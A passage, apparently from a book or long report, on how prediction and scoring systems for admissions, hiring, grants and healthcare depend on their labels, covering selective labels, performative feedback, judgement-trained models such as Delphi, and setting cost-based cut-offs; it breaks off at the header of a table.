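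Prediger also asks whether a table linking test scores to carpentry grades would hold for Fred's sister, Sally, who may not resemble the group it came from. He asks the same about predicting Fred's grades in cosmetology, or in radio and TV repair, where Fred's similarity score is 3. In each case the school would have to assume that scores relate to grades in the same way for people unlike those in its records. Prediger suggests that a counsellor might need to establish a reasonable degree of similarity before using a success estimate at all.

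His suggestion is statistically cautious, but it is hard on students who differ from the existing members. The difference lowers their resemblance scores and is also treated as a reason to distrust any evidence that they would succeed. Whether that evidence is reliable depends largely on how they differ, which a single similarity score doesn't show. If Sally has the same scores as the boys who did well in carpentry, and sex doesn't affect how those scores relate to grades, the table will work for her. If Fred's mechanical reasoning is far below that of anyone who has taken radio repair, the school has much less evidence about how he would do.

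### Prediger's remedies and their limits

Prediger's main recommendation was to use the two statistics at different stages. Similarity scores would suggest courses for a student to look into, and the student would use success estimates while exploring them. A high similarity score was a reason to find out more, and the school told students on its report form that they could still consider horticulture even with a score of zero. One of his arguments for starting with similarity was that schools can easily record who belongs to an occupation, whereas success at work is hard to define and measure. This practical difference also helps explain why systems so often predict membership.

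He suggested choosing the group more carefully so that similarity scores would not reflect its faults. The Toledo analysis left out students who had dropped out, who said they were unhappy with their course, or whose vocational grades averaged below 1.8 on a four-point scale. Fred's scores therefore compare him with "successful and satisfied" students. This removes some bad examples, but a threshold of 1.8 is low, and all the remaining students count equally, so a student who resembles the barely adequate majority will outscore one who resembles the few who excel. It also cannot add good examples who never enrolled, because the school has no grades for them.

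A college could also change the group's average by hand. For example, it might set the maths average for its engineering students well above the real one, so that applicants need better maths to look similar. The college would then be setting a standard and using the similarity formula to apply it. That may be an improvement, provided the college admits that the target comes from its own judgement about what engineers need. The college couldn't use its records to show that applicants close to the invented average would do well, because that average doesn't describe a real group of students.

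Prediger suggests that once Fred and his counsellor know why a score is low, they might plan activities and study to raise it. This is good advice if the obstacle is weak mechanical reasoning and the work requires it, but if the obstacle is a difference that has no bearing on the work, Fred would be changing himself without becoming better suited to it.

Prediger tested the reports on about 900 students in 12 high schools, and nine of the schools then surveyed 166 of them. Asked for the main way in which the scores had helped, 38 per cent said they had looked into courses they hadn't thought of before, and 34 per cent said the scores had supported choices they had already made. Only 6 per cent said the scores had told them which course to enter. That is encouraging evidence that most students did not take resemblance for a verdict. The survey was informal and the schools chose who took part,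 so it could not show whether anyone ended up on a better course. (Psychologists spent part of the 1970s arguing over what would count as showing that for an interest test.)

Prediger worried that if he analysed all 12 areas together, the factors would mostly separate girls from boys, which would be of little use to a counsellor. He converted the interest scores so that each student was compared with others of the same sex, and he divided the areas into four that enrolled mostly boys, four that enrolled mostly girls and four that were mixed. Boys received scores for the mostly male and mixed areas, and girls for the mostly female and mixed ones. Carpentry was in the mostly male group, so Sally's report would have had no carpentry score even if her aptitudes and interests matched those of a successful carpentry student. Students applied for whatever courses they liked and were not placed by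 test scores, so the enrolments partly reflected what boys and girls had chosen. Those choices then determined which courses the report form could suggest to the next students. To find out whether the carpentry table held for girls, the school would have had to enrol some girls in carpentry and record how they did.

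## Labels taken from past decisions and outcomes

Like the Toledo school, most institutions that build a prediction system don't know how the people missing from their records would have done. The developers have to find a label in the files they have, and different labels can rank the same applicants differently.

Suppose the hearing-aid firm has records on 1,000 past applicants. Group A is 500 people from the university where most of the firm's managers studied, and group B is 500 people from elsewhere. In each group, 200 people could do the job well. The firm hired 150 people from group A, of whom 100 could do the job well, and 60 from group B, of whom 50 could.

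| Label | Group A | Group B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired | 150 of 500 (30%) | 60 of 500 (12%) | A |
| Capable, among the hired | 100 of 150 (67%) | 50 of 60 (83%) | B |
| Capable | 200 of 500 (40%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | Neither |

A model trained on the label "hired" predicts whom the managers will hire. Group B does better on the label "capable, among the hired" because the managers were choosier when hiring from that group. The firm wants to know who is capable, but it can't use that label because it never found out how the 790 people it rejected would have done.

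Those 790 include 100 capable people from group A and 150 from group B, or 29 per cent of the people from group A and 34 per cent of those from group B. If the firm went back to them for more staff, it would be more likely to find capable people in group B, but a model trained to predict who was hired would direct it to group A.

Real vendors use labels like these. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) explains that one common approach is to predict the recruiter's decision, which lets the vendor use data on every applicant. Another is to predict who will be hired, but count everyone who got no interview as a failure. If the hearing-aid firm counted all 790 rejected applicants as incapable, group A would lead by 20 per cent to 10. A low chance of being chosen would lower these figures, as it lowers Tatsuoka's joint index.

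### Predicting cost in place of need

An outcome recorded for everyone can still be a poor proxy for good work. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) lists some proxies used in hiring software: sales for a sales representative, staying a year for a flight attendant, and average client ratings for a tutor. A salesperson who is rude to customers and unhelpful to colleagues can have high individual sales while reducing the company's total sales.

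In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that used medical costs as a proxy for health needs, affecting millions of patients. US health systems used it to find people with complex health needs and offer them extra help, including dedicated nurses and more appointments. The algorithm predicted each patient's total medical costs for the following year from a year of insurance claims, with details such as age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified automatically for the programme, and doctors considered the others above the 55th.

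The researchers compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, such as $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, for reasons that may include difficulty in getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The algorithm therefore understated Black patients' need for care, even though it forecast their costs accurately.

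Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same kind of data, again leaving out race, to see how much the label mattered. They then looked at the 3 per cent of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
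| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the others. The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, an effect that someone who checked only overall performance might have missed.

Doctors who saw the original scores did little to correct them. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme, and would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. If it had picked the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions at each score, the figure would have been 26.9 per cent.

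The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. On its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. With a label that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The 2019 paper ends with a plan to put a better label into a future version of the product. Some sales material for such tools still mentioned cost in 2023. That year, Wang and colleagues chose eight consequential prediction systems that were still in use, including one from the health company Optum, whose sales sheet listed "cost, risk and quality".

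The usual account of this case is that the developers wanted to measure need and chose a bad proxy. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* suggests another reading, in which the health systems simply wanted to save money and cost was the right label for that aim. If so, critics would have to object to the aim itself, and switching to a better measure of health would not resolve their objection. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the programme was meant at least partly to save money.

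Need is itself a proxy for benefit here. The programme was supposed to go to the patients who would gain most from it, and health systems assumed that these were the sickest. But a very ill patient might gain little from another appointment. To measure the gain, a hospital would have to compare how similar patients do with and without the programme, just as Durlauf's planner must compare outcomes for similar students when assigning them to colleges.

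### When only the chosen have outcomes

Hospitals at least had a cost for every patient. Employers and lenders usually have selective labels, meaning they know outcomes only for the people they hired or lent to. Wang and colleagues give two examples. Upstart, a lending company, can observe defaults only among people who received loans. HireVue's hiring models use assessments of people already on a company's staff.

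Random admission is the simplest remedy. If the hearing-aid firm hired 50 people at random from each group, it could expect about 20 in each to be capable, whatever its managers had thought of them. This works only if the firm treats the new recruits like any others and measures their work fairly. It also requires many recruits. Even with 50 from each group, an estimate of 40 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. About 60 of the 100 recruits would be bad at the job, a risk a hospital could hardly take when choosing surgeons.

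Reweighting uses the existing records instead. If recruiters interviewed one in twenty applicants with a certain profile, each person interviewed counts as twenty. The method assumes that recruiters interviewed at least some people with every relevant profile, and that they didn't choose between people with the same profile using something that predicts success but is missing from the data. The second assumption fails for the hearing-aid firm, because its managers saw something in the 60 people they hired from group B that the records left out. Since 50 of those 60 were capable, reweighting by group would put the number of capable people in group B at 417, when there are only 200.

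Li and colleagues had better grounds for reweighting. They studied 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters screened applicants using an online form, without meeting them, and the researchers could see most of that form. The recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants at this stage, and only about one interview in ten led to a hire.

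The company also assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. Suppose a strict recruiter and a lenient one each receive 1,000 similar applications. The company hires 5 of the 50 people the strict recruiter interviews and 8 of the 75 the lenient one interviews. The 25 extra interviews lead to 3 extra hires, so about 12 per cent of these borderline applicants are worth hiring by the company's own standard. This calculation assumes that the lenient recruiter would have interviewed everyone the strict one did, and that recruiters affect who gets hired only by granting interviews. It also gives no information about applicants whom even the most lenient recruiter would reject.

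The same comparison can test the assumption behind reweighting. If recruiters could spot talent missing from the data, the strict ones should have ended up with better interviewees, but Li and colleagues found that they did not. Among interviewees, those whom recruiters were most inclined to pick were no more likely to be hired, and perhaps slightly less likely.

### Interviewing people to learn about them

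Li and colleagues then tested a way of collecting new labels without choosing at random. An ordinary model ranks applicants by their estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. Their alternative adds a bonus for uncertainty, because an interview with an unusual applicant will improve later estimates more than one with a familiar type. In the notation used for centour scores, the rule is approximately

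score = estimated chance + 1.96 · D/√n

where D is the applicant's Mahalanobis distance from the average and n is the number of past interviews in the data. The model began with 2,617 interviews. A typical applicant with an estimated chance of 20 per cent and a D of 1 would score about 0.24. An unusual one with an estimated chance of 12 per cent and a D of 6 would score about 0.35 and go ahead. A centour score would count the same distance against the second applicant.

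| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Estimated share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Model with the uncertainty bonus | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

The estimates in the last column, which come from reweighting, suggest that both models would have chosen much better than the recruiters, and that exploration made choices only modestly worse over the 16 months of the test. The bonus shrinks as interviews accumulate, so a group that gains from it at first will keep its gains only if its members do well. In an extension, Li and colleagues simulated changes in applicants' potential over time and found that the exploring models learned about those changes better.

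The test used old records, which limited how much the models could explore. They could learn only from people the recruiters had also chosen to interview. If a model selected 50 theatre graduates and recruiters had interviewed five of them, it received five results. If those five were the best of the 50, the model would have overestimated theatre graduates, though the comparison of strict and lenient recruiters makes this less of a worry.

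The label is a greater limitation. "Hired" here means that the company made an offer and the applicant accepted, so the models predict what the company's own interviewers will decide. Among the few recruits with performance ratings or promotions on record, Li and colleagues found noisy evidence that high scorers also did better at work. This is somewhat reassuring, but if the hearing-aid firm's managers favour graduates of their old university in interviews, exploration will produce a more accurate estimate of that favouritism.

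### How a forecast can make itself true

A firm that doesn't explore can keep a mistaken forecast for years. If the firm gives a group low scores, it hires few of the group's members and so collects little evidence that could correct the scores. Wang and colleagues add that people in the group may stop applying if they expect the system to misjudge them.

Some labels record an outcome that the rejection itself caused, which then seems to justify the rejection. If the foundation refuses Haruka a grant because she is unlikely to become an engineer, and she can't afford the degree without one, its records will show that she did not become an engineer. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In the paper's example, a bank decides that a borrower is likely to default and charges a high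 interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Suppose 500 men and 500 women with files like Haruka's apply to the foundation each year, and it has 500 grants. Of those who get a grant, 70 per cent become engineers, and of those who don't, 20 per cent do. These rates are the same for both sexes. A committee gives 300 grants to men and 200 to women. The foundation then trains a model on who became an engineer, with sex among the features, and gives the next year's grants to the highest scorers. It retrains the model after each round. (To keep the example short, each round's outcomes arrive before the next begins.)

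| Round | Forecast for men | Forecast for women | Grants to men | Grants to women | Men who become engineers | Women who become engineers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | – | – | 300 | 200 | 250 (50%) | 200 (40%) |
| Model, round 1 | 50% | 40% | 500 | 0 | 350 (70%) | 100 (20%) |
| Model, round 2 | 70% | 20% | 500 | 0 | 350 (70%) | 100 (20%) |

The gap has grown from 10 percentage points to 50. From round 2 on, the forecasts are exactly right, and retraining will not change them. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because it is best for the data that its own use produces. In *Performative Prediction*, a later survey with the same main title, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

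### Why accuracy cannot vindicate the score

The model's predictions improved because the foundation made men's and women's lives more different, so its hit rate is a poor defence of it. In the committee's round, the best guess from sex alone would have been right for 55 per cent of applicants. By round 2, predicting "engineer" for the men and "not an engineer" for the women was right for 75 per cent, though the number of engineers was 450 in every round. If the committee had started by slightly favouring women, the model would have given women all the grants and been just as accurate.

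The foundation could raise the hit rate further by giving no grants. Only 200 of the 1,000 applicants would then become engineers, so a model that predicted failure for everyone would be right 80 per cent of the time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to predict well. Learning means fitting the world as it is, and steering means moving it to a state that is easier to predict. Both raise the accuracy measured after the system is in use.

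Mathematically, the difficulty is that the model appears twice in the measure of error. If 𝒟(θ) stands for the data that result from using a model with settings θ, its performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from 𝒟(θ)

where ℓ is the error on a single case Z. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whichever model the developers choose. Retraining finds the best θ for the data produced by the previous model, which need not be the θ with the lowest performative risk.

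Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, which we can read as two groups with success rates that start at ½ + μ and ½ − μ. A model that forecasts ½ + θ and ½ − θ moves each real rate a further εθ from ½. If μ is 0.1 and ε is 0.3, the groups start at 60 and 40 per cent. Forecasting those rates moves them to 63 and 37 per cent, and forecasting the new rates moves them to 63.9 and 36.1. With repeated retraining, the forecasts eventually settle at θ = μ/(1 − ε), which gives rates of about 64.3 and 35.7 per cent.

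The squared error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), where the model forecasts 75 and 25 per cent. The real rates are then 67.5 and 32.5 per cent, so each forecast is off by 7.5 percentage points. The average squared error is 0.225, still lower than the 0.230 of the stable model, whose forecasts match the real rates exactly. Exaggerating the difference between the groups widens the real difference, which makes individual outcomes easier to predict.

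Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if small changes in the model have a small enough effect on the data and the error function has a suitable shape. The foundation's rule doesn't meet the first condition, because a group with even a small lead in the forecasts gets every grant. Its model can settle on favouring men or favouring women, depending on where it starts.

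In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were impossible because people would react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a published forecast could still come true if the outcome varied continuously with the forecast. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that, however people respond, calibrated forecasts (ones whose probabilities match how often the events happen) can be found efficiently, even when a small change in the forecast makes the outcome jump.

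He also shows that this can be worth little. In his example, the chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 per cent or lower, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who switches at random between 50 per cent and slightly above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but explains none of the variation in outcomes and has a squared error of about 0.25. Always forecasting 0 would make the event happen only 1 per cent of the time and reduce the error to 0.01. Whether it would be good to make the event that rare depends on what the event is.

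Performative effects can also make a useful forecast look wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, points out that doctors often predict an illness in order to prevent it. If they succeed, the patient stays well despite the forecast. Models later trained on the records can then make patients seem low-risk when treatment was what protected them. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that rated hospital patients with asthma as less likely than others to be readmitted. These patients had been more likely to go to intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. A hospital that sent them home because of their low scores would have deprived them of that treatment.

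### Forecasts for each possible decision

Much of the recent research still aims at accuracy. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field as the search for algorithms whose models work well on the data those models bring about. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) discusses another option, in which developers choose an error function that rewards good outcomes as well as accurate forecasts. In the invented example, the foundation could not decide who gets its 500 grants by aiming for as many engineers as possible, because every way of handing them out produces 450 engineers. It would need some other standard, such as equal chances or financial need.

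It could also ask for a forecast of what would happen under each possible decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of a government that will impose social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above one half. In a simplified model where an outbreak always happens without distancing and never happens with it, no single forecast can be right, because a high forecast leads to distancing, which prevents the outbreak, and a low one leaves the outbreak to happen. A pair of forecasts, "many cases without distancing, few with it", is right whatever the government does.

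Haruka's two figures would be a 70 per cent chance of becoming an engineer with a grant and 20 per cent without. If success means becoming an engineer, the first figure is her chance of success if placed. The difference between the two is what the grant would do for her. Both are the same for a man with the same file, so the reason for preferring him disappears. But after two rounds of giving every grant to men, the foundation has no recent records of women with grants. To estimate a woman's chance with a grant, it would have to go back to the committee's 200, assume that the men's figure applies to women, or fund some women and record how many become engineers.

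Feedback can't distort a conditional forecast only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the decision. If the foundation turns Haruka down and tells her that 20 per cent of people like her become engineers without a grant, she may stop looking for other funding, which would make the 20 per cent too high.

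## Models trained on people's judgements

The foundation could ask people to judge applicants instead of waiting for outcomes. Suppose it pays 20 teachers and engineers to read 2,000 old applications and say whether each applicant was suited to an engineering degree. It then trains a model to predict their answers and runs the model on Haruka's file. The readers can judge everyone who applied, including the people the old committee turned down, so the foundation no longer has selective labels. The new labels are also judgements of suitability, unlike "became an engineer".

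The model's output is still a forecast, as it is when a model predicts court rulings. If the model gives Haruka a score of 0.7, it predicts that about 14 of the 20 readers would call her suited. The score doesn't mean that she has a 70 per cent chance of doing well, or that she meets 70 per cent of the standard. It also doesn't show why the readers would disagree. They might disagree about how good her maths is, or they might agree about that and disagree about whether the money should go to poorer applicants.

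### Asking for facts and asking for a verdict

If a rule depends only on facts, an institution could ask people about the facts and have software apply the rule, which seems cheaper than asking people for verdicts. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this method gives the same answers as asking people if something breaks the rule. They invented four codes, each with three features, any one of which counted as a violation.

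| Code | What breaks it | Extra violations when people judged only the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing for an office or school | Showing a lot of skin; text or images; short shorts or a short skirt | Under 8 percentage points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in a block of flats | Large; badly groomed; aggressive-looking | 15 to 20 points |
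| Comments on a forum | Negative remarks about race, religion and similar traits; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |

For each code, the researchers chose 2,000 images or comments and had 20 online workers label each one in each condition. In the descriptive condition, workers said whether each of the three features was present. They never saw the code, and the researchers counted a violation if a worker said any feature was present. In the normative condition, workers read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. No one worked in both conditions for the same code.

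Judgements of the facts alone produced more violations under all four codes, although the two methods should logically agree. For instance, one person might call a Labrador large, while another who knows that the building bans large dogs might decide that it isn't large enough to keep out.

The share of items on which the two conditions differed significantly ranged from 3.5 per cent for comments to 37.8 per cent for meals, and was 63 per cent among meals whose features people disagreed about. The 3.5 per cent is weak evidence on its own, because a test at the 5 per cent level can flag up to 5 per cent of items when there is no real difference. The average over all 2,000 comments is better evidence, and there the gap is small but clear. With only 20 labellers per condition, the test could also have missed many real differences.

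Counting any yes as a violation can't fully explain the gap, because people in the descriptive condition were also more likely to report 11 of the 12 individual features. The rule may explain part of it, because it compounds mistakes. If a careless labeller has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly ticking each of three features, the chance of at least one wrong tick is 27 per cent.

Balagopalan and colleagues added a third condition to test whether the people who saw the code judged differently only because they knew more about the situation. In this condition, people judged the facts after learning, for example, that the clothes were for an office or school, or that the meals should be "healthy and wholesome". Their answers still differed from the verdicts under all four codes. For meals and dogs, the added context did not significantly change the average. For comments, the share of items that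 differed from the verdicts rose from about 4 to 10 per cent.

The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging whether a rule was violated because wrongly finding a violation could hurt someone, whereas a wrong description is only a mistake. Suppose a labeller is 60 per cent sure that a dog is large. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the labeller should say "large". If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, the labeller should be at least two-thirds sure before finding a violation, and so should let the dog stay. The experiment did not measure how people weighed these errors, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

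It made no significant difference whether people gave their verdict before or after assessing the facts. The order may matter in court, however. Balagopalan and colleagues cite a study by R. J. Simon and L. Mahan in which jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if they had first estimated the probability that he committed the act.

### What the gap does to a model, and what it means for hiring

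Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text models on each set of labels and tested them against people's verdicts. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations. Using those labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. For forum comments, using a larger language model improved accuracy by about 2 per cent, while training the smaller one on verdicts improved it by about 5.5 per cent. These comment results varied considerably between training runs.

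The test favours models trained on verdicts because it uses verdicts as the right answers. That makes sense if the aim is to reproduce human judgement. The researchers leave open whether people should settle the facts before applying the rule, or reach a verdict and then find the facts that justify it.

An employer can't infer much about the size of the problem from these figures. The researchers picked items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the percentages don't show how often the two methods would disagree on an ordinary batch of cases. All the labellers were online workers in the United States and Canada. A standard for a job also includes weights, comparisons between applicants and estimates of future performance, none of which a dress code needs. In hiring, the gap might even run in the opposite direction. The benefit of the doubt favours the dog's owner, but a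 recruiter who is unsure about an applicant could worry more about a bad hire than about an unfair rejection. No one in the study had to predict anything, so it doesn't compare predictions of who is likely to be hired with judgements of who should be.

If the hearing-aid firm collects facts such as "has led a team" and applies a rule to them, it can't assume that the results will match its managers' verdicts, so it has a reason to check. But it may not want them to match. Suppose the managers quietly waive the minimum for record-keeping when an applicant went to their old university. A model trained on their verdicts would learn to do the same, while applying the rule to the facts would keep to the firm's actual standard.

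No direct replication seems to have appeared. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports a similar pattern in AI models that judge whether a scenario breaks a rule. The models found violations of a rule less often when given the full set of rules than when given that rule alone. But the models gave a verdict in both cases, so the difference can't come from asking for facts rather than a verdict. Some newer datasets are designed to separate facts from verdicts. Annotators for *NoRA* (2026), a collection of first-person scenes, wrote down five to ten facts about each scene before giving reasons for what to do next, and were told to avoid words such as "rude". They still knew that a conclusion was coming, which may be enough to change what people report as fact.

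Collecting people's verdicts doesn't keep base rates out either. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) describes experiments by Jaeger on when people call someone negligent for not taking a precaution. On a 21-point scale, people rated skipping the precaution about 5 points more negligent when told that 90 per cent of others took it than when told that only 10 per cent did. Whether the precaution was cheap enough to be worthwhile moved ratings by only 1.1 points, which could have been due to chance. Legal doctrine, by contrast, treats common practice as evidence of what people ought to do, but not as conclusive. If verdicts on suitability work the same way as these ratings, the foundation's readers might mark Haruka down because few engineers are women, and the model would learn this as part of their standard.

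### The inversion problem

People also give verdicts at a particular moment, perhaps in a hurry. In *The Inversion Problem* (2023), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue that developers often predict what people do while hoping to learn what those people think or want. Their example is a "smart" pantry that learns to stock whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and used to buy only small bags. The pantry orders larger and larger bags and accurately predicts what the owner will eat, but the owner would rather eat less.

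The name comes from problems like sonar, where a submarine's crew uses physics to work back from echoes to the objects that caused them. Kleinberg and colleagues think developers need psychology to work back from behaviour to the state of mind behind it. More data about behaviour won't do this, because it only improves forecasts of behaviour.

The same problem arises in software that automates experts' work. A model trained on radiologists' reports predicts what a radiologist would say about an X-ray, but a hospital wants the judgement that the radiologist's expertise supports. Studies suggest that radiologists may make up to 25 per cent more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. They may also ignore how common a disease is, or expect a positive scan after several negative ones. A model trained on their reports will learn these mistakes along with the expertise. Kleinberg and colleagues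 list college admissions and résumé screening among the cases where developers overlook the problem.

The evidence is better for social media than for expert judgement. In an audit of Facebook, the feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, even though users' stated preferences showed no such bias. The tool that suggests new friends did not show this pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute the difference to speed, since people scroll through posts almost automatically but think before adding a friend. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. A recruiter who gives each form a few seconds may be more like someone scrolling than someone choosing a friend, though this is only an analogy.

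One remedy is to collect careful judgements on a small sample and use them to correct a larger set of hasty ones. Suppose the hearing-aid firm's recruiters, working quickly, approve 40 per cent of applicants from group A and 30 per cent from group B. The firm has them reread 500 of the files slowly, and they approve 40 per cent from each group. A model trained on the quick decisions would reproduce the 10-point gap in its forecasts, and the slow sample shows the firm what to correct. Even an imperfect correction can help. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that search engines improved once engineers allowed for people's habit of clicking on the top result.

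To make a correction, though, the firm must decide which judgements to trust. This is easy with baseball umpires, because the rulebook defines the strike zone as a rectangle and the zone umpires actually call is visibly shorter, wider and roughly oval. No rulebook defines a good circuit tester. The firm might reasonably prefer the slow verdicts, but a recruiter who favours people from a particular university may still favour them after an hour's thought. Solving the inversion problem would then show the firm accurately what its recruiters believe on reflection, but the firm would still have to decide whether they are right.

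The same doubt applies to the labels that Balagopalan and colleagues treated as correct. Their labellers worked through batches of images for a target pay of at least $12 an hour, and might have given different verdicts with more time. The researchers recommend collecting verdicts under carefully designed conditions, and admit that this would cost much more.

### Delphi and its critics

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI, a US research organisation, put a system called Delphi online. Users typed in a situation and got a moral verdict, for example that killing a bear was wrong, that killing a bear to save a child was okay, and that killing a bear to please a child was wrong. Its developers had trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mostly from online workers (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021, *Can Machines Learn Morality?*). Users soon found worse answers, including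 that genocide was okay if it created jobs. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the website added a disclaimer within days, and soon afterwards terms that users had to accept.

Delphi's developers called it descriptive, meaning that it modelled facts about moral beliefs, such as "people think abandoning babies is bad", and did not itself claim that abandoning babies is bad. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, replied that making a moral judgement means saying how things ought to be, so a system that gives moral judgements is normative whatever its developers intended. They did not object in principle to using such data to study what people believe. The published version of their critique, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), adds that anyone who wants to use a model for that should compare it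 with established methods such as surveys.

In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues themselves compared Delphi with surveys. Researchers for the World Values Survey have reported people's moral views since 1981, but reporting them doesn't mean endorsing them. Claiming that everyone should follow the majority would require a further argument, which Jiang and colleagues said they did not offer.

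Delphi's developers are right that predicting a verdict need not mean giving one. A historian could train a model on letters from the 1850s to predict what their writers would have said about slavery, without agreeing with any of it. Talat and colleagues go too far if they mean that such a model would be normative too. But Delphi answered "It's wrong", as a person giving a verdict would, whereas a survey report identifies the people surveyed and gives the share who held each view. In the revised paper, Jiang and colleagues wrote that Delphi predicts "the correct judgment" 92.8 per cent of the time. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) is more carefully worded. It gives the same figure as the rate at which Delphi matched the labels, and describes Delphi as predicting the judgements of US participants, most of them white and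 educated.

Better wording doesn't settle how people will use the output. Delphi's developers also had it pick the most "morally positive" sentences for a story generator. The generator acts on those scores without anyone reading them as survey results, so its designers have adopted the labellers' majority view as their rule. Talat and colleagues have the stronger argument here, although the designers' choice makes the system normative, not the act of prediction. A suitability score works the same way. "Fourteen of the 20 readers would probably call her suited" is a forecast, but it becomes the foundation's verdict once the foundation funds everyone who scores above 0.5.

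The developers also tested Delphi against a standard of their own. They combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make about 8,100 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement by Delphi as an error. The error rate was 1.3 per cent. When they changed "have" to "should have", it fell to 0.2 per cent, so the model had picked up some difference between describing the world and saying how it should be. (Bhargava and colleagues make a similar comparison with newer models.) A purely descriptive test would have measured whether Delphi matched what its labellers would say, even if they would have denied someone a right. Jiang and colleagues accept that their evaluation was partly prescriptive. They then collected more judgements on subjects such as race and gender and retrained the model, which cut the two error rates to 0.7 and 0.1 per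 cent. That was probably an improvement, but it meant choosing training data with a moral aim.

Talat and colleagues also object to averaging. The average of a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox can be very close, because there is a true weight and people's errors partly cancel out. Moral questions, they argue, have no answer that anyone can check the way they can check a weight, and a majority can be prejudiced, as majorities in parts of Europe are against Roma people. Jiang and colleagues reply that if there are moral truths, averaging many opinions might still approach them. This would work only if people's errors differ. If each of the foundation's 20 readers is off by about 10 points at random, the average will be off by only about 2. If they all mark women down by 5 points, the average will also be 5 points too low for women, however many readers the foundation hires.

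Combining verdicts can produce a position that nobody holds. Suppose the foundation considers an applicant suited if she is both able and committed, and three readers judge Haruka.

| Reader | Able? | Committed? | Suited? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every reader has applied the standard correctly, yet a model that learned the majority answers would rate Haruka able, committed and unsuited. Jiang and colleagues point out that moral philosophers also start from conflicting judgements and work towards consistent principles. Philosophers do that by arguing about which judgements to give up, and Delphi's developers acknowledge that it does not resolve conflicts in the way the philosophers' theories require. If Haruka asked why she was unsuited, one reader would say she lacked commitment and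 another would say she lacked ability. The foundation would have to decide which reader was right before it could answer her.

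## From a score to a decision

A model produces a score whether it learns from outcomes or from people's verdicts, and the foundation needs a rule that turns the score into a grant or a refusal. The simplest rule is a cut-off, which should be set according to how bad each kind of mistake would be.

### How costs set the cut-off

Suppose an applicant called Ren has a probability of 0.3 of completing an engineering degree if the foundation pays for it. Suppose too that this probability is correct, so that 30 per cent of people with files like his would complete the degree. Funding someone who then drops out is a wrong acceptance, or false positive, and we can call its cost c_FP. Turning away someone who would have finished is a wrong rejection, or false negative, with a cost of c_FN. For an applicant whose probability of success is p, funding has an expected cost of (1 − p) · c_FP, and refusing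 has an expected cost of p · c_FN. Funding is the better choice when refusing would cost more, which is when

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

| Cost of a wrong acceptance | Cost of a wrong rejection | Cut-off | Expected cost of funding Ren | Expected cost of refusing him | Decision |
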